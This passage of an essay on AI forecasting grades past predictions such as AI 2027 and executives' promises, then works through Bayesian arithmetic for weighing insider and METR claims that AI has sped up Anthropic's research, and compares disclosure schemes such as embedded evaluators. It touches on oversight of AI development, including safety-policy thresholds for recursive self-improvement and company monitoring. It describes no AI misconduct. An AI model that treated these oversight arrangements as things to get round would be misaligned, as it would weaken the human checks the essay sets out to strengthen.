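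Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were accurate too. As it predicted, coding agents took off while agents for personal errands struggled to find users. But it had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and by early 2026 the group thought the real lead was two months at most.

The group graded itself by averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave a lower score than the 75% it would have got by averaging the 15 individual predictions. Seven of those predictions were about computing power, and it didn't want them to dominate. Todd notes that by August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although many people had thought it extreme. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. In reality, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

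One prediction that first looked poor came to look good within a year. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and in its first grading the group judged that progress was well behind this. Based on METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress includes gains from more chips, so the speed-up in research alone would be higher.

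Time horizons, by contrast, have grown more slowly than forecast. A central version of the group's old model predicted that AI systems would do three-week tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's horizon at that success rate was three hours in March. Reaching three weeks by the end of the year would take more than five doublings in nine months, over twice as fast as the recent trend.

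### What company leaders promised

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. If he meant all the world's code, he was wrong. An anonymous scorecard, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), says that after the deadline the prediction "quietly became 'at Anthropic'". Even at Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, 14 months after he spoke. He was right about the direction, and few people outside the industry expected anything like 80% so soon.

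Anthropic's official forecast is the most ambitious. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, able to use any software a remote worker can and to work alone for days or weeks. To make the forecast testable before its deadline, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in November 2025 what AI should be able to do at stages during 2026 if powerful AI was going to arrive by March 2027. He thought it was unlikely to arrive by then.

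As of December 2026, the forecast has a few months left. The results in mathematics are impressive by the standards of a Nobel Prize, but Anthropic's forecast was for "most disciplines". The best models still don't meet Epoch's standard for employees and, according to McCandlish, can't do the most important parts of model training alone. Unless unreleased models are much better than anyone has reported, the forecast will be wrong.

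OpenAI met its deadline for an automated research intern, but it wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the result itself. In October 2025 Sam Altman set September 2026 as the target, and on 6 September the company announced that it had one. A stricter evaluator could have decided that the agents fell short. They succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, and a person stepped in for more than half of those successes, which suggests that the agents did fewer than one in five of these tasks unaided.

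Elon Musk has the worst record. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. In late 2025 he was still promising widespread robotaxis by the end of 2026, and Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) would have counted even hundreds of cars as a success. According to Intelligibberish, he has also predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running, most recently by the end of 2026, so his forecasts have been no use for planning even if one eventually proves right.

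### Six months or eighteen

Todd's rule for such promises is to expect something in six to 18 months if a company leader says it will happen in six.

| Promise | Promised wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | 3–6 months | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months; less elsewhere |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | 11 months | Just over 10 months, by its own measurements |
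| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | 21–24 months | 21 months so far |
| A million robotaxis (Musk) | Up to 20 months | More than 90 months so far |

OpenAI's intern forecast fits the rule. Amodei's prediction fits only if we count just Anthropic's code and AI was writing 90% of it by September 2026. Musk's robotaxi predictions are far from fitting, though they predate the period Todd studied and required machines to cope with real streets. The rule seems to work best when a company predicts what its own software will do inside the company.

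The rule is also imprecise. Its threefold range matters little for a six-month promise but a great deal for longer ones. Applied to Anthropic's March 2025 promise, it would put powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2031. That range includes most of the dates in the first view and some in the second, so the rule is no help in choosing between them. Nobody has yet been able to test it on promises that long.

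### Why the record settles less than it seems to

The misses in the table aren't independent. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened on four AI questions, and experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters' four probabilities were 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been

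0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000,

which would discredit the forecasters completely. But the same advance in language models lay behind all four. If they were bound to happen together or not at all, the chance was as high as the smallest of the numbers, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but it is closer to one surprise than to four.

Success on short-term questions may also not predict success on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had come due with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters weren't noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. Predicting FrontierMath results correctly shows a grasp of one benchmark, but the date of powerful AI depends on things that haven't come up yet, such as whether AI can learn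 good judgement about research.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits such a formula. But Todd and Cotra also hedged against the trend, and that made their forecasts too slow, so anyone forecasting a year or two ahead should have a specific reason to depart from it.

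Forecasts about the economy have gone differently. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, predicted in 2016 that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists and the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that he now says he was "way early". AI made scans cheaper to interpret, so hospitals did more of them. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only read scans. His forecast was much more accurate about the software than about the radiologists, since he thinks regulators have by now approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans.

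Richard Hanania makes the same distinction for the whole industry in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He writes that people who said AI would improve very fast have been right, but the growth and job losses that were supposed to follow haven't appeared. Todd and most other forecasters had expected little economic effect by now. There are some early signs of an effect on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they saw no widespread displacement.

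So far, insiders' forecasts have been more accurate about test scores than about jobs. AI's limited effect on the economy doesn't refute their dates for powerful AI, though, because a person can expect the technology soon and its effects much later, as Scott Alexander does.

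## How to combine an insider's claim with independent estimates

Track records help readers decide how far to trust a forecaster in general. Readers also need a way to weigh each new claim, for example when someone at an AI company says that AI has doubled the company's pace. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Most mistakes come from the numbers people put into the rule, so it helps to go in order:

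1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Estimate how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true, and if it were false.
3. Find out what private data it rests on, and who outside the company has checked them.
4. Remove whatever the starting forecast already counts.
5. Multiply, then work out what the result changes about the date of powerful AI.

Sam McCandlish's statement that "AI is speeding up our research" would be true even if Claude had saved only one researcher an afternoon. METR's version is that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. This could be proved false because it gives an amount, a comparison period and a kind of task. Numerical claims also need a margin. METR calculated 1.97 for one of Anthropic's indicators, which is just short of a doubling,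 but no forecast of powerful AI depends on so small a difference. In the examples below, "doubled" therefore means at least 1.8 times as fast.

### Would the speaker say it anyway?

David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony should convince us of a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. For ordinary claims, the lesson is to consider above all how often people make them when they aren't true. An executive who announces historic progress every quarter is very likely to announce it when it happens, but the announcement is almost no evidence of progress because the executive also makes it when there is none.

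In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed "cheap talk", messages that require no sacrifice from the sender. They showed that listeners learn less from these messages the more the sender's interests differ from theirs. Michael Spence had shown in 1973 that an action requiring a sacrifice can be more informative, provided the sacrifice is greater for people who are bluffing.

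Anthropic's share offering contains both kinds of message. The prospectus predicts that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). A company hoping for a valuation of $1.5 trillion or more would write that whatever its researchers had found. A later filing is more useful. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it says that Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its own safety policy at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. The company had planned that, by that point, it would have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers and would monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. American investors can also sue over false statements in a prospectus.

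The admission is still weaker evidence than it looks. It rests partly on what Anthropic expects from its next models, and lawyers encourage companies to disclose anything that might later embarrass them. Crossing the line also hurts the company only if it then does what it planned, and so far it has said only that it is evaluating the implications. Investors may even like the news, since recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan on thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

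A company's spending can be more convincing than its written claims. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, but it could sell some of that computing power to customers, so its managers evidently think researchers gain a lot from it. The spending shows that they sincerely believe this, but they could still be wrong, as were the programmers in METR's 2025 trial who sincerely overestimated how much AI helped them.

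OpenAI has also published figures that help its rivals. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes the company's data on how well each model predicts unseen text after pre-training. The data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. A company that only wanted to impress people would have left out the years with little improvement, so the figures are probably honest. They may still be misleading, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced this pattern.

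### A worked example

The numbers here are all invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI has doubled a company's pace, and then an insider says that it has. The forecaster thinks insiders would say so with 90% probability if it were true and 50% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so the new odds are

0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45,

which is a probability of 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%.

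Now suppose an outside reviewer reports a doubling instead. The forecaster thinks a reviewer would report one with 70% probability if it had happened and 10% if it hadn't. The ratio is 7, which raises the probability of a doubling from 20% to 64%. The reviewer is less likely than the insider to report a real doubling, but much less likely to report one that didn't happen.

If the forecaster hears from both the insider and the reviewer, multiplying the two ratios gives 76%. That is right only if the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the insider is wrong. METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied and interviewed its staff, so in a case like that the forecaster should stay much closer to 64%.

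The forecaster still has to turn this into a date. Suppose she gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if AI has doubled the pace, and 15% if it hasn't. Before the review, her overall chance was

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 15% = 22%,

and afterwards it is 37%. Her belief about the pace rose by 44 percentage points, but her forecast rose by only 15, because a doubled pace doesn't guarantee an early SAR and an ordinary pace doesn't rule one out.

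### People who have read the same data

If three insiders make the claim and the forecaster treats them as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.8 three times and reaches 59%. But if all three have read the same internal analysis, the second and third add almost no evidence, and she should stay near 31%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this point in 2001 about a guru's followers, who tell us nothing new if they would repeat the guru's opinion whether or not it was true.

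Real colleagues are usually somewhere in between. Suppose that once the first insider has spoken, the second would agree with 95% probability if the claim were true and 85% if it were false. The second opinion then raises the probability of the claim only from 31% to 33%.

The same problem arises with forecasts. Suppose three forecasters all started at 20% and are now at 31%. Their average is 31%, which is right if they all read the same report. If each learned something different, the combined evidence supports 59%, higher than any of them believes. Jonathan Baron and colleagues argued in 2014 that averages tend to be too close to 50%, and that analysts should push them further away from it. Here that correction would lower the average, even though the evidence raised every forecaster's estimate. It is safer to ask each forecaster where they started and what changed their mind.

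In November 2026, different people's estimates often relied on the same report, an assessment by METR. Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single source for their new dates, and Paul Christiano relied on it too. Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong to expect so little acceleration, and that Buck Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. The people involved are also close to one another. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano. All these people became more worried within a few weeks, mostly because of one document. Their agreement is some evidence, since any of them could have read it and found it unconvincing, but it is much weaker evidence than several separate investigations would provide.

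A forecaster can easily count METR's report twice by accident. The AI Futures Project's November dates already reflect the report, so moving them earlier because of it uses the same evidence again. In the invented example, multiplying the odds by 7 twice raises the probability from 20% to 92%.

### When the evidence surprises the model

The AI Futures Project had the most at stake in November because it had published its probabilities beforehand. Even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by then. METR's figures implied a speed-up of that size, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

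Either something unlikely had happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high. By keeping only the simulations that matched 1.7, the group ignored the possibility that the estimate was too high. A forecaster who fully believed the 4% and trusted METR as much as the reviewer in the example, with a likelihood ratio of 7, would have raised the probability of so large a speed-up to only 23%. That forecaster should have concluded that METR had probably overestimated the speed-up.

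But few forecasters believe their own models that fully. If this one gave the model an 80% chance of being right, and thought such a speed-up 40% likely if it was wrong, the starting probability would be

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40% = 11%,

and METR's finding would raise it to 47%. So a large change was reasonable for people who already had doubts about the model, as its authors did. The calculation doesn't justify treating 1.7 as a fact.

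### Too late or too fast?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. On thezvi, he asked whether they had really needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying, and what they had expected METR to find.

A forecast made before a review should already allow for what the review might find. The forecaster who starts by giving the doubling a 20% chance should expect the reviewer to report one 22% of the time. That report would raise her estimate to 64%, and its absence would lower her estimate to 8%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 20%, so she can't expect the review to raise or lower her estimate on average. Someone who already gave the doubling an 80% chance would go up to 97% after the same report, a much smaller change in percentage points. Mowshowitz says his changes in November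 were minor because he had already made the major ones.

The published numbers support him. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, so METR's 1.9 was not far from what careful readers already knew. (The Haiku figure covers progress from all causes, while the 1.7 that surprised the AI Futures Project covers only AI's contribution. If AI's share of the Haiku speed-up was 80%, as in METR's figures, AI contributed a speed-up of about 1.5 times.) The new information was mainly that outsiders had seen the records behind the numbers and thought AI was the main cause of the speed-up.

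His argument is weaker for general warnings from company staff. They had been predicting rapid progress for years, including when it came more slowly than they said, so a warning alone had a low likelihood ratio. Readers also couldn't reliably tell whether to adjust the companies' claims up or down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers had good reason to suspect Anthropic of exaggerating, but those who discounted the report for that reason would have moved further from the truth.

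Karthik Tadepalli thinks people changed their minds too fast, and he calls their changes "suspiciously asymmetric". According to Rodriguez, he had tested METR's result against public data, expecting to find fault with it, but ended up convinced. By 22 November he had changed his mind again.

One way to test for asymmetry is to check how people responded to evidence in the other direction. OpenAI's November report contained richer data than METR could publish about Anthropic, and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. OpenAI's researchers also have very good models, so this result is some evidence about Anthropic too. Suppose it was 30% likely if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace and 60% likely if it hadn't. It would then halve the odds of a doubling, and a forecaster who had gone from 20% to 64% because of METR's report should have come back down to 47%. Anyone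 who changed their forecast by years after METR's report but not at all after OpenAI's should be able to explain why. The reason could be, for example, that Anthropic's internal models were much better.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Their finding overlaps with Tadepalli's point about computing power for experiments, so a forecaster who has already allowed for one should give the other less weight.

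The rule applies to Tadepalli's objection about the step from a SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). METR's report is about as likely whether that step is quick or slow, so its likelihood ratio for the step is about 1. Suppose two people treat the report the same way, and both raise their chance of an early SAR in 2027 from 15% to 50%. One thinks TED-AI would have an 80% chance of following within the year, so their chance of TED-AI rises from 12% to 40%. The other puts that chance at 10%, so theirs rises from 1.5% to 5%. Much of the disagreement about how fast to update therefore comes from an earlier disagreement about whether skill at AI research carries over to other work.

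### Conclusions without their evidence

Redaction makes such arguments hard to settle, as the dispute over Ord's reading of the test scores shows. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, Ord finds that the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had let it publish. METR also says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

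Shlegeris is right that an objection to the public evidence can't refute a conclusion that rests mostly on something else. But the same reply would work against any objection, so it can't restore full confidence in the conclusion. Readers have METR's judgement but little of its evidence, so they should ask how often a reviewer in METR's position would get a judgement like this wrong.

Normally other researchers find some of a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose that without them there is a one-in-four chance of a serious undetected error, in which case the reviewer would report a doubling half the time whatever the truth. The chance of such a report is then

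0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50% = 65% if the pace has doubled, and

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20% if it hasn't.

The likelihood ratio falls from 7 to 3.25, so the forecaster ends at 45% instead of 64%. Secrecy lowers the ratio mainly by making false reports more likely to survive.

The reviewer's independence also affects how much weight these numbers deserve. METR, which is funded by donations, disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one of the report's co-authors during the project and that the co-author had declined. METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw. None of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time, but Mother Jones reports that METR has said some have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Still, METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May, it had judged that the company's case about automated research wasn't adequately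 supported.

The cuts are hard to interpret because they could hide weak or strong evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when a seller can prove good news and loses nothing by doing so, buyers should treat silence as bad news. That reasoning fails when the seller has another reason to keep quiet, and Anthropic has one, since it says the details would help rivals go faster. The cuts are therefore no reason for readers to move their estimate from where METR's judgement puts it.

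A reviewer can help by showing which conclusions depend on non-public evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where such evidence shaped its view. Readers can then discount only the parts they can't check.

### Making claims easier to check

| Method | What outsiders learn | Who can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-access review | A reviewer's judgement on one question at one time | The company, by cutting evidence |
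| Embedded evaluators | Findings from people who stay inside the company | The company, to a degree that depends on the agreement |
| Forecast registered in advance | Whether the company's private data helped it predict | The company, unless it has to reveal every forecast it registers |
| Compelled disclosure | Facts that the company might not have volunteered | Whoever writes the exemptions |

Deeper access lets a reviewer reach firmer conclusions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a risk assessment in which METR could drop the caveats that its earlier projects had needed. METR also thinks reviewing a company at regular intervals is more promising than reviewing each model when it goes on sale, because companies use their models internally first. But a company has to invite the reviewers, and it could decide not to invite them if it expected an unwelcome answer.

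Embedded evaluators make that choice less important, because they are already at the company when something happens. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms from October 2026. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

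Other evaluators have less freedom to publish than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So METR's silence would be at least some evidence that it had found nothing wrong, but SecureBio's would be none. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters had reported days earlier that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. If a regulator assigned the reviewers, companies could not be suspected of picking sympathetic ones.

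A company can register forecasts in advance without letting visitors in. OpenAI did a simple version of this when it announced its target for an automated research intern almost a year ahead, but it also decided whether it had succeeded. Forecasts of benchmark scores would work better, because others can measure the scores. Anthropic already forecasts how future models will perform, and showed METR some of those forecasts, according to thezvi. It could put each forecast in a file, publish a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change, and release the file when the model comes out. Rivals would learn little, because they see the scores at that point anyway. If the forecasts beat a straight-line extrapolation of public scores several times in a row, outsiders would have quantitative evidence for trusting the next one. The company would have to release every file, since otherwise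 it could register many forecasts and reveal only the best.

Companies tend to back away from voluntary promises to disclose when those promises become inconvenient. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* noted in 2025 that AI companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new models. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested a subpoena for METR's full report, which would settle one dispute. A standing duty to disclose would help forecasters more, because companies couldn't wait until their results looked good.

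OpenAI itself wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Such a law would have to specify which measures to publish and when, because companies now use different ones. Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude "leads", while OpenAI publishes the share of tasks that its agents complete. Nobody can compare the two figures, so readers can't yet tell whether the companies are moving at different speeds or only describing themselves differently.
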